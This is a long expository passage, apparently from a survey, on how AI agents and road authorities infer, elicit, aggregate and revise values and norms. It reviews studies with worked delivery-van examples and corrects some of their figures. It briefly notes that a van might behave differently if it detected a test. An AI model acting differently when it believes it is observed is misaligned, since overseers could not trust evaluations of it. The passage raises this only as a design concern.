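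Finally, a designer can leave the agent no discretion over some norms. Alcaraz's strict taxi puts avoiding violations ahead of reward, because a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty. He also lets a human operator switch norms on and off, but suggests a protected set that no operator can change. The agent may still break a protected norm when norms conflict. Protection also would not have stopped the taxi that waited for evening, because it used an exception in the norm.

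Protection therefore suits norms that need few exceptions. The road authority could protect a ban on driving at people and leave the minimum gap open to justified violations. The van could then move over for the ambulance, but not onto the verge where the crew is working.

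## Deciding which value an action serves

A delivery van may make room for an ambulance to protect the patient or to spare its owner a fine for blocking emergency vehicles. An observer would see the same action in either case. Anyone who wants to check an agent's values, or learn people's values from their actions, has to infer the value from the action, and usually several values fit.

### Why an action does not reveal its value

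One action can promote several values at once. A van that slows from 90 to 70 km/h burns less fuel and is less likely to hurt anyone, so a concern for sustainability, safety or both would explain it. The same ambiguity occurs in conversation. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), which examines language models steered towards particular values, notes that a follow-up question can count as engagement, curiosity, an attempt at personalisation, or a mixture of these.

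One value can also call for opposite actions. For safety, a van should slow down in fog but speed up when it joins a motorway. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe two people who appeal to the same value but disagree about a polluting factory. One defends it because it brings the community jobs, and the other opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Developers face this problem when they interpret a value for a new setting. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) warn that such subjective interpretations may make a system treat a value inconsistently across contexts.

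An observer sees only the action and cannot tell from it alone which value it serves. Several values could have led to the same action, and each could have led to a different action in other circumstances.

Even so, an observer can learn more from some actions than from others. Suppose a van chooses by a weighted sum, with a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on sustainability. Slowing down raises both scores, so the van would do it whatever w is, and an observer learns nothing about the weights. Lengthening its gap makes the van safer but uses more fuel. On the motorway scores used earlier, the van would choose a 2.0-second gap over a 1.0-second one only if w is at least 0.5625, so an observer who sees this choice can rule out any lower w.

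This inference holds only if safety and sustainability are the only values involved. The company may prefer long gaps because they lower its insurance premiums. Likewise, slowing to 70 km/h adds 19 minutes to a 100 km trip, so an observer can conclude that something took priority over punctuality, but cannot tell what it was.

Observing an agent for longer does not necessarily reveal which value its actions serve. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) cites a 2000 proof by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that behaviour never determines a unique reward function, the rule that scores an agent's actions, because infinitely many such rules make the same behaviour optimal. People also make mistakes, so their actions may not reflect their values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) points to critiques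 of attempts to estimate a person's preferences and rationality together without further assumptions. For example, a driver who keeps a long gap may care about safety or may just be bad at judging distances.

### How much behaviour gives away

Starace and Soule measured the problem with agents whose values they had assigned. The language model Llama 3.1-8B played characters moving around a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The researchers then trained classifiers to recover a character's motivation and belief system from its actions, using 10,338 episodes.

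The classifiers identified the motivation in 98–100% of cases, but the best one identified the belief system in only 34%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule explain that motivations show directly in behaviour, as when a character driven by wealth keeps collecting resources. But helping another character could come from altruism, the hope of a returned favour or a plan to build a coalition.

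Safety was one of the motivations, so an observer can easily recognise at least some values when each agent has a single main drive and the drives lead to different actions. The 34% is harder to interpret because the language model did not always stay in character. In one published example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to the authorities. The researchers think the model's safety training probably caused this. The classifier still recognised chaotic evil characters best, at 59.4%. Its accuracy fell when other language models played the characters, so it had probably learned some patterns specific to Llama as well as general signs of a belief system.

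An observer who can also intervene has more to go on. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* simulates the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of 1,000 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The simulated proposer has two values, wealth and fairness, and also forms an idea of the prevailing norm from earlier responses. Its demand is a mixture:

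demand = k × (demand its values favour) + (1 − k) × (demand the norm favours)

Suppose the norm favours a demand of 500 and the proposer demands 600. The proposer's values might favour 700 with a weight of one half, or 900 with a weight of one quarter. A program that tries thousands of combinations can find several that fit the demand equally well.

The researchers tested two ways to narrow down the estimates. In one, the program plays the responder and gives unusual replies, such as rejecting a demand lower than any rejected so far. This changes the proposer's idea of the norm but not its values, so the next demand helps the program tell the two apart. In the other, the program asks "what if" questions about past events. Both methods increased confidence in the estimates, and asking questions took fewer interactions. However, the simulated proposers followed exactly the formula that the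 program was trying to fit, which people would not.

A road authority could use the same idea by testing vans on a track where the safest option differs from the most economical one. It would have to disguise the test, since a van could behave differently if it detected one.

### Asking people what they value

In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's stated values help a program predict which of two conflicting norms they would rather keep. The norms were agreements in a location-sharing app for families. In one scenario, Paul wants his eight-year-old daughter Mary to share her location when she reaches the park, but not to share it with him between 3 and 5 pm, when he has a meeting. If Mary arrives at 4 pm, the app has to break one of the agreements.

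The researchers used five values: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. Participants divided a pie chart among them to show how much each value mattered in general, and divided another to show how far each agreement supported each value. For every value, the program then compared the two agreements' distances from the participant's general profile:

prediction = |agreement 2 − general| − |agreement 1 − general|

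A positive result favours agreement 1. The paper works through this example:

| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General profile | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agreement 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agreement 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The paper prints 0.2 for safety, but the formula gives 0.1. More importantly, the formula measures how closely an agreement matches the person's profile rather than how much it supports the person's values. This person cares most about safety, and agreement 2 supports safety far more than agreement 1 does (0.5 against 0.2). Yet safety counts in favour of agreement 1, because 0.2 is closer to the person's own 0.3. If the program instead multiplied each agreement's shares by the general profile and added the results, agreement 2 would score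 higher, at 0.23 to 0.21.

In the study, 396 adults played either parents or eight-year-olds and produced 1,067 conflicts. A statistical model combined the five predictions with two simpler facts: which agreement was newer and which required sharing rather than forbidding it. All versions of the model also allowed for differences between participants.

| Information used | Preferences predicted correctly |
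|---|---|
| Order of the agreements | 68.4% |
| Order and values | 75.1% |
| Order and type of norm | 77.6% |
| Order, type of norm and values | 77.9% |

Adding values to the model improved its predictions by 6.7 percentage points when its only other input was the order, but by 0.3 points, or about three conflicts, when the type of norm was also an input. Kayal and colleagues report that both improvements in fit were statistically significant. They do not describe testing the model on a separate set of conflicts, so all the percentages may be somewhat too high.

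Values may have strongly influenced people's preferences even though the gain was small. Parents may require a child to share a location mainly for safety and forbid it mainly for privacy or independence, in which case the type of norm already carries much of the information about values. The study does show that a designer who only wants to predict preferences can predict them nearly as well without asking about values.

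Participants' average ratings of the agreements were highly reliable, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1, and predictions based on these averages (74.4%) were slightly better than those based on each participant's own ratings (72.3%). Individuals could still have disagreed about which values an agreement serves, because this kind of reliability score rises with the number of raters. With about 200 raters in each role, an average correlation of only 0.14 between any two people would be enough for a score of 0.97.

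### Asking for reasons

Liscio and colleagues asked people to make choices and explain them. Their opening example is a household that may have installed solar panels for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. Their data came from a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 written reasons.

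The researchers compared five ways of estimating how each person ranked their values. One used only the choices, one used only the reasons, and three combined them. If a person chose a policy associated with sustainability but wrote only about cost, the combined methods gave priority to the written reason. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. Estimates that dealt with such mismatches were closer to the judgements of human evaluators.

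The evaluators were not the participants, so the comparison shows that the program's interpretations of the participants were much like other readers', but both could be wrong. For example, someone who chose a policy to save money may write about the climate because it sounds better.

Liscio and colleagues acknowledged that a mismatch between a person's choices and reasons can come from an error by the program or from a real inconsistency in the person. They therefore proposed asking people about the mismatch, starting with those for whom it was largest. In simulations, this did no better than standard ways of choosing whom to ask.

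*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collects more detail from participants, who fill in general questionnaires once and then choose and rank the values relevant to each question. They do this separately for their own view and for what they think their community expects, even where they disagree with it. The separation is useful because someone who answers "safety comes first" may be reporting a social norm rather than their own priority.

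### Value lists made for one context

People may also disagree about which value an action serves because the value labels are too broad. Schwartz's ten values have to fit every human activity, so "self-direction" or "universalism" only vaguely describes a view about wind turbines. Axies, a method tested at Delft University of Technology, instead produces lists of values for a single context. Annotators read opinions on the topic one at a time and record the value behind each. Software chooses opinions unlike those the annotators have already seen, so they cover a wide range without reading everything. The annotators then meet to merge their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

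Two groups of three researchers each made one list of values for lifting Covid-19 restrictions and one for energy policy. The energy lists included values such as energy independence and landscape preservation. Each person spent a little over an hour reading, and each group spent about two hours merging.

Two policy experts rated how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. Agreement between the experts was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.74 after they discussed their differences and rated again. They rated the values made for a context as significantly more useful in that context than Schwartz's values or those made for the other context.

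Next, 72 online workers labelled citizens' opinions with values from either an Axies list or Schwartz's. The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

| | Schwartz's values | Axies values |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | Poor | Significantly higher, but still low |
| Individual values | Two reached fair agreement | Many reached fair agreement, and some substantial |
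| Labels per opinion | Fewer | Significantly more |

Specific labels therefore make it easier to decide which value an action serves, but they don't settle the question. Workers found the more specific energy values less clear than Schwartz's. They had particular trouble with "distrust", which stood for the view that governments and large companies should not solve citizens' problems for them. They also rated 22.5% of pairs of energy values as hard to tell apart, compared with 11.1% of Schwartz's pairs.

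The two groups' lists for the same topic differed, but every value in one had a counterpart in the other. The test was lenient, since two values counted as counterparts if workers had applied both to at least one of the 100 sample opinions.

A context-specific list of values is also hard to reuse in other settings. A designer who knows that someone values "landscape preservation" can infer little about what that person would want from a delivery van. A specific list does capture how people's priorities can change between settings, as when someone who generally puts freedom above safety puts safety first in a pandemic. A designer could start with a specific list to find out what people mean, and link each entry to a general value for use elsewhere.

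### Learning a society's values from its choices

Researchers call the wider task value inference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide it into finding the relevant values, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining different people's rankings. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) introduced a method for one-off decisions that learns what values mean to a society and how its members rank them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends this to sequences of actions, such as a whole car journey.

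The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. It sorts them into groups with similar weights. For a journey τ, group g has the score

score_g(τ) = w_g1 × alignment₁(τ) + w_g2 × alignment₂(τ) + …

The alignments, one for each value, are the same for everybody, and only the weights w depend on the group. The program learns both in a repeated cycle:

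1. It shows agents pairs of journeys and asks which one they prefer overall, and which one is better for each value taken separately.
2. It adjusts the alignments and weights to make the agents' answers as likely as possible. The larger the difference between two scores, the more confidently it predicts the preference.
3. It moves each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce that agent's overall preferences.
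4. By trial and error, it learns how to act for each group's weights, and uses the journeys from this practice to ask new questions.

The questions about separate values are important because without them the program would have to guess why an agent preferred a journey. The researchers explain that learning from observed behaviour alone is risky because it may produce scores that identify the best behaviour but cannot rank the rest.

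They tested the method on two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents drove a car and cared to different degrees about achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The table shows the share of new comparisons that the method and an earlier algorithm, PbMORL, got right, averaged over ten runs:

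| Comparison | New method | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Car: overall preference | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car: achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car: safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car: comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |

In the car results, the two methods differed by less than 2 percentage points in predicting the agents' preferences, but by 13 points in judging which journey was safer. A program can therefore predict people's choices well and still misjudge the values behind them, and someone who checked only the predictions would hardly notice.

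The new method also sometimes learned two sets of weights that ranked journeys differently but produced the same driving, so someone watching the finished cars could not have told those groups apart.

The method condensed the car society's 14 different sets of weights into four to six groups. Such a summary may be useful, but it hides some minorities.

Each simulated car agent also gave about 400 answers before the main cycle began, more than most people would be willing to give. The researchers say that real applications would need fewer questions. The method takes its list of values as given. If a driver slows down to enjoy the view and the list contains only achievement, safety and comfort, the program will attribute the choice to some mixture of those three.

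### Language models as judges of values

A language model can cheaply label thousands of texts with values, but it is hard to decide what counts as a correct label. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 posts from the social network X expressed each of the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's list. The raters first received training and had to pass a short test. They agreed that a post saying that not every disability is visible expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility.

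The researchers measured agreement by the correlation between two rankings of the 19 values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
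| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

For the adjustment, each person rated 25 more examples that an earlier group had disagreed about. The adjusted model therefore matched people better than they matched one another.

Epstein and colleagues note that their measure exaggerates disagreement. Most ratings were 0, and two people who each saw a single, different value in a post got a slightly negative correlation even though they agreed that the other 17 were absent. The measure also excluded posts in which neither person saw any value. But part of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including personal and societal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. A resident who cares about safety may also be quicker to see safety in a van's slow driving.

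Raters were closest to the group's average on personal security and fairly close on preserving nature, values relevant to a road authority concerned with safety and sustainability. They may have agreed only because few posts expressed these values, in which case most raters would give them a 0.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reports much higher figures for the same model, GPT-4o. The model named the one main value behind each option in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and two of the researchers judged whether its answers were appropriate. They approved 92% of 800 answers and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.833).

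The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning, and only had to decide whether the chosen value was reasonable. If an option serves both safety and sustainability, they could have approved either. The study also assumes that each option has one dominant value, so the approval rate cannot measure how often that is true.

Value ratings also differ between language models. In *Value Faces* (2026), 12 models rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the values that people showed in 245 conversations, and the ratings of any two models differed by an average of 0.84 points. A designer who uses such ratings could therefore get noticeably different results by switching models.

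GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may better predict how the average reader would label a text. But when two readers disagree, no single label can match both. A model is therefore most useful for finding texts that people interpret differently, so that a designer can ask whoever wrote them what they meant.

### Does the agent need to know?

One could reasonably object that an agent never has to decide which value an action serves, because it can score the action on every value, apply its weights and choose. Serramia and colleagues score norms this way, and their method does not have to single out civility as the value that picking up litter serves. On this view, naming a single value adds nothing and discards information about the others.

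The objection is right about choosing. A van that knows how slowing down affects fuel use, risk and arrival time has all it needs to set its speed. But the effects alone do not explain why it chose that speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing from 90 to 70 km/h changes the score for safety by +0.3, for sustainability by +0.2 and for punctuality by −0.4. A van slows down if the weighted total is positive. The last two columns show what the total would be if the van ignored one of the values:

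| Van | Weights: safety, sustainability, punctuality | Total | Ignoring safety | Ignoring sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 1, 5, 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| C | 2, 2, 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 3, 5, 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All four vans slow down, and the action affects every value in the same way each time. Van A slows down for safety and would not do so otherwise, while van B does it for sustainability. Van C needs both reasons, but either would be enough for van D. A labelling method that allows only one value per action will therefore misdescribe vans C and D.

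These differences matter when a company has to explain its vans' behaviour. Tzeng and Dignum argue that an explanation should cover the values an agent considered and the reasoning behind its trade-off. The company would mislead residents if it said van B slows down for safety, even though slowing down does make the road safer.

The reason also matters when circumstances change. Suppose the vans switch to electricity from wind farms, and driving slowly no longer affects sustainability. The last column gives the new totals. Vans A and D still slow down, but B and C go back to 90 km/h. Someone who had seen all four slow down before the switch and concluded that they cared about safety would be wrong about B and C. An agent that learned to copy their behaviour, without learning the weights, could make the same mistake on a new road.

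The third case is revising a norm. The switch to wind power gives the road authority a reason to reconsider a 70 km/h limit if it introduced the limit to save fuel, but not if it did so for safety. As Bench-Capon and Modgil argue, an agent also needs to know a norm's purpose to decide whether an unforeseen situation justifies an exception.

The objection is still partly right, because a norm can have benefits its designers never intended. A speed limit introduced to save fuel also prevents crashes, and an authority that considered only the original purpose might repeal it and see injuries rise. The authority needs to know the norm's purpose to recognize when to review it, but should consider its effects on every value when deciding what to do.

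The authority that adopts a norm can record which values it had in mind and how much weight it gave each, so nobody has to infer the norm's purpose from behaviour. A company can do the same for vans that use explicit weights. For people, and for agents that have learned their behaviour without such weights, an observer still has to ask which value an action serves, or find a situation in which the values favour different actions.

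## Whose values count, and what happens when they change

People who share a road rarely agree on how much safety matters compared with sustainability. Suppose a delivery company gives safety a weight of 0.1, a motorist gives it 0.7, and both give the rest to sustainability. With the scores used earlier for the minimum gap, a weighted sum selects 0.5 seconds for the company and 2.0 seconds for the motorist. If the road authority averages the two safety weights, it gets 0.4 and selects 1.0 second, which neither would have chosen. If it counts four motorists for every company, the average rises to 0.58 and the gap doubles to 2.0 seconds.

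A norm that fits one person's values may therefore fit a group's badly. Whether a norm fits the group depends on who belongs to it and how the authority combines their views. The people affected can negotiate, or a program can merge their value systems with a formula.

### Negotiating over norms

In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) designed agents that bargain over the norms themselves. In their example, a hospital's administration puts patient safety first and wants physicians to treat patients. Its legal department puts privacy first and wants physicians not to disclose sensitive information without consent. A government agency puts national security first and wants its officers to have access to that information. Limits on sharing information can delay treatment in an emergency, and they hinder the agency when a patient is involved in a national security case.

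An offer in Nova is a set of norms. Each norm is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation, and specifies who is bound, to whom, under what condition and for what action. An authorisation is stronger than an ordinary permission because the party that grants it can violate it. If the hospital authorises an officer to see a record and the officer cannot get it, the hospital has broken the norm.

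To answer an offer, an agent changes one part of a norm at a time. Each change earns the weights of the values it serves better, minus the weights of those it serves worse. Narrowing access from the whole agency to a single officer, for example, scores

weight of privacy − weight of national security

With invented weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the hospital gains 0.4 from this change, and an agency with the opposite weights loses 0.4. The agent looks for long chains of changes in which each change improves the offer by its own values. It first proposes the results of the longest chains and is meant to move to shorter ones as the deadline approaches. Among equally good proposals, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last offer. It accepts an offer that scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

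In the sample negotiation, the agency first asks for unconditional authorisation to access patient information. The hospital changes the authorisation to a prohibition. The agency restores the authorisation but limits it to cases of national security. The hospital then narrows it to one government officer, producing a norm that neither side proposed at the start.

The researchers tested Nova on 16 computer science students, who played the agency while a program played the hospital. Seven students had the hard goal of getting unrestricted access. The other nine had the easier goal of getting access for a single officer in national security cases. The students also negotiated against a simpler program, which conceded one step per turn regardless of how much time was left.

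| Average result | Hard goal: Nova | Hard goal: simpler program | Easier goal: Nova | Easier goal: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of agreement for both sides, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds needed | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating of the agreement, 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Collaboration, 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Transparency, 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

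Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The students' three ratings were significantly higher for Nova only when the students had the easier goal. The test is therefore modest evidence that people like negotiating with such an agent, and weaker evidence that the agent produces better norms. The quality score is an average of the two sides' scores, so 0.5 could mean that both got half of what they wanted, or that one got everything and the other got nothing.

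Everyone in a Nova negotiation has to accept the result, so a party with no allies can still refuse a norm that harms it. This protects only those who take part. In the example, the negotiation is about patients' records, but the patients are not included and the hospital represents their interest in privacy. Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of parties grows, which is a problem for a system like a motorway, with thousands of users.

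### Merging value systems with a formula

Aggregation replaces bargaining with a calculation that combines many value systems into a shared one. An earlier method by Lera-Leri and colleagues offers a range of formulas, from a utilitarian one that minimises the total distance between the shared value system and everybody's own to an egalitarian one that minimises the largest distance. If three people put weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on safety, the utilitarian formula gives a shared weight of 0.4, which leads to a gap of 1.0 second on the motorway. The egalitarian formula gives the third person more influence, so the shared weight rises to 0.6, halfway between the extremes, and the gap to 2.0 seconds.

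Under either formula, everyone gets the same result, even if it represents nobody well. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement. A person's value system consists of weights for the values and scores for how well each option serves each value. Each person also has a tolerance, which is meant to limit how far the group's agreement may depart from that person's view.

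In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. They score the safety of the private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and they put weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 on safety. A friend's loss from a shared score is

loss = ((shared score − own score) / (1 − own weight))²

The loss grows faster for people who care more about the value. If all four friends had to agree, the smallest total loss would come at a score of about 3.1, below the plain average of 3.5, because the second friend cares most about safety and gave the car a 3. As with Elessar's formula, people can gain by exaggerating. If the first friend claimed a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the shared score would rise to about 6.6, unless the others left the group.

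The groups form without a central authority, in a repeated cycle:

1. Each agent links to others whose value systems are within both sides' tolerance.
2. It moves part of the way towards the agents it is linked to, while its own original views pull it back.
3. It drops links to agents that are now too far away and adds links to any that have come close enough.

The pull of the original views weakens over time, so linked agents end up with the same value system.

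The printed procedure does not fully enforce the tolerance, because it compares agents' current positions with one another and not with their starting positions. Suppose five agents put weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on safety, and none will accept a change of more than 0.25. Each is within 0.25 of the next, which is close enough to form a link, so all five could be drawn to 0.5. That would move the first and last by 0.4. Checking against each agent's original weights would prevent this.

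Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey described earlier and on 36 countries in the 2017 European Values Study. They set four levels of tolerance, based on how far apart the participants were:

| Tolerance | Groups in the energy survey | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 45 | 11 |
| Second | 8 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 1 |
| Highest | 1 | Not run |

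When participants in the energy survey were divided into eight groups, one group ranked supplying the rest of the Netherlands with sustainable energy as the best of six policies, and another ranked it last. A single consensus would have hidden that disagreement. Of the two groups of countries, the mostly Western European one leaned towards permissiveness, and the mostly Eastern European one, which also included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religion. Each country was a single agent, so a minority within a country appeared only as a share of that country's weights.

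The method left fewer people with an agreement far from their own views than the utilitarian consensus did. The egalitarian consensus also avoided very bad results in the energy survey, but gave most people a worse fit than the separate groups did. Some of the method's improvement is automatic, because people in smaller groups compromise with fewer others, and a person alone in a group keeps their own views. The researchers also gave everyone the same tolerance at each level, so the results do not show how far real people would be willing to compromise.

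Minorities benefit because their views stay visible, but this does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. At the lowest tolerance, the energy survey produced one large group and many much smaller ones, often of a single person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in areas where different groups predominate. This might work for wind farms, but a minority spread across the municipality would have no area of its own, and vans on the same stretch of motorway need one minimum gap. In both cases, the authority would still have to choose between the groups' agreements.

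### Who gets a say

Negotiation and aggregation both begin after somebody has decided whom to include. Designers who use value-sensitive design start by listing the stakeholders and their values, but the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that the approach has no precise method for identifying stakeholders and no ethical theory to determine which of their values deserve support. Even if every delivery company ranked punctuality above pedestrians' safety, that would not show that the authority ought to do the same.

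Later critics extended the argument. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists two complaints: designers can claim unearned moral authority for their own views, and the method cannot justify trade-offs between values. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* cites a study that found many designers identify stakeholders poorly, and asks who then takes part in the design process.

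Friedman and her co-author David Hendry deliberately avoid committing to one ethical theory because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement". According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they offer a list of 13 values, including privacy, human welfare and environmental sustainability, as an incomplete starting point. They have changed their position on whether any values are universal and now give no definitive answer. Their method separates designers' values from stakeholders' values and from those a technology explicitly supports, according to its website, *About VSD*. This helps address the complaint about designers' hidden views, but it doesn't help decide whose values should prevail.

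Other researchers add the missing theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes van Wynsberghe's version for healthcare robots, which draws on the ethics of care and requires attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. These requirements could give the road authority a reason to take residents seriously, but they could not determine how much fuel a safer gap is worth. The capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be, gives firmer guidance in some cases. It could support a rule that people must be able to walk through their town safely, whatever the companies prefer. Such a rule sets a minimum, and the authority would still have to choose among the norms that meet it.

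Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, instead uses a procedure in which participants deliberate about their values, norms, goals and means. Deliberation can change people's minds, which averaging their values cannot do. But someone still has to choose the participants, and future generations cannot be among them.

The criticism is still current. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) finds value-sensitive design poorly equipped to distinguish defensible values from users' preferences. Even with the replies, somebody still has to choose the theory or the participants, but an authority can make that choice visible by publishing the list of people it counted and repeating the calculation with other reasonable lists. If the gap changes from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, as in the opening example, the list matters more than the formula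 and deserves most of the public debate.

### When norms and values come apart

An agreement that suits everyone today may no longer suit them when people join, leave or change their minds. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its members' values align with the norms that govern it, so members can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. They think a system can work well near equilibrium without fully reaching it, and that some disobedience may even be desirable.

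They distinguish six kinds of misalignment, mostly with examples from a pandemic:

| What is out of line | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone does not wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for people whose values oppose it |
| A person's values and society's | A lung patient works with people who do not wear masks |
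| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule remains after the pandemic ends |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

An authority that looks only at compliance would miss several of these. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that track misalignment over time and distinguish members who endorse a norm from those who follow it only because they fear sanctions.

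Not every norm violation is a call for reform, as Slavkovik and colleagues argue. The idea for the equilibrium paper came from a working group at a 2025 seminar, and De Vos, Fornara and colleagues record the group's discussions in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*. One of the group's cases is a person who values the traditional family and lives in a country that bans abortion. This person might have an abortion and also protest against abortion, violating the norm without wanting it to change.

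A system can return to equilibrium through norm revision or value reflection. In norm revision, the organisation changes the rules. In value reflection, members reconsider how they rank their values or how strongly they hold them, or notice a preference they had been unaware of. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a system needs both. An organisation that always adjusts its norms to its members may end up following passing or eccentric demands. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation can deal with lasting disagreement only through ever more rigid or complex norms.

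Norms that change too slowly fall behind new technology and become irrelevant, but if norms or values change too often, people cannot coordinate. The researchers also expect tipping points, where a shift in values forces a norm to change or a successful norm lastingly changes what people value. They do not know where these points lie. Their paper is a research agenda with six open challenges, including how to represent norms and values so that a program can compare them. It contains no working system or experiment.

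An equilibrium can also produce bad outcomes. If all the delivery companies cared only about cheap transport and the norms let them drive as they liked, their values and norms would align perfectly. Pedestrians in nearby towns would still get hurt, but they would not count if only the companies were members of the system.

### Revising sanctions while the system runs

Researchers have tested part of norm revision. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. While the cars were driving, their program changed the fines for breaking these norms. Its two objectives were short trips and few cars at a standstill.

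The program recorded how often cars broke each norm and whether traffic met the objectives. It used these records to estimate, for each traffic condition, how likely success was when cars obeyed each norm and when they broke it. It then looked for higher fines if obedience helped, or for fines that would allow more violations if violations helped, and it could set a fine to zero.

The researchers ran 12 experiments, combining three populations of drivers with four pairs of norms. Each norm had four possible fines, so each pair had 16 combinations of fines in each of two traffic conditions, or 16 × 16 = 256 settings. The researchers compared six strategies for choosing the next setting, and the table shows how many revisions two of these strategies needed on average. The first decides only whether violations of each norm should rise or fall, and the second also calculates by how much, considering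 both norms together. The last column shows the average for trying settings in random order, which is (256 − k) / (k + 1) revisions if k settings work.

| Settings that worked, out of 256 | Direction only | Direction and amount | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 63.3 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 50.4 |
| 24 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 84 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The program clearly helps when good settings are rare, but less than Dell'Anna and colleagues say. In their hardest experiment, a random search would explore about 25% of the settings on average. They give the average as 98.8%, which is the worst case. Their best strategy explored about 5%, so it was roughly five times as fast as random search. When a third of the settings worked, it was no faster.

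The program also had an accurate estimate of the drivers' preferences, and those preferences never changed. It would need further development to handle the shifts in values that concern Ajmeri and colleagues. They also point out that norm revision usually responds to effectiveness or compliance, not to values. This matters on the ring road, where neither objective counted crashes, so the program could cut the fine for driving too close whenever this kept traffic moving.

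The fines also affected drivers unequally. In the evenly mixed population, up to half the cars could break a norm when the fine was 1, a quarter when it was 2, and none when it was 3. At a fine of 2, only the drivers with the largest budgets could afford a violation. A program that chose this fine because traffic flowed well would in effect be selling the richest drivers the right to break the norm. An authority that revises sanctions automatically should therefore check who complies as well as how many do.

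### Reflection or steering

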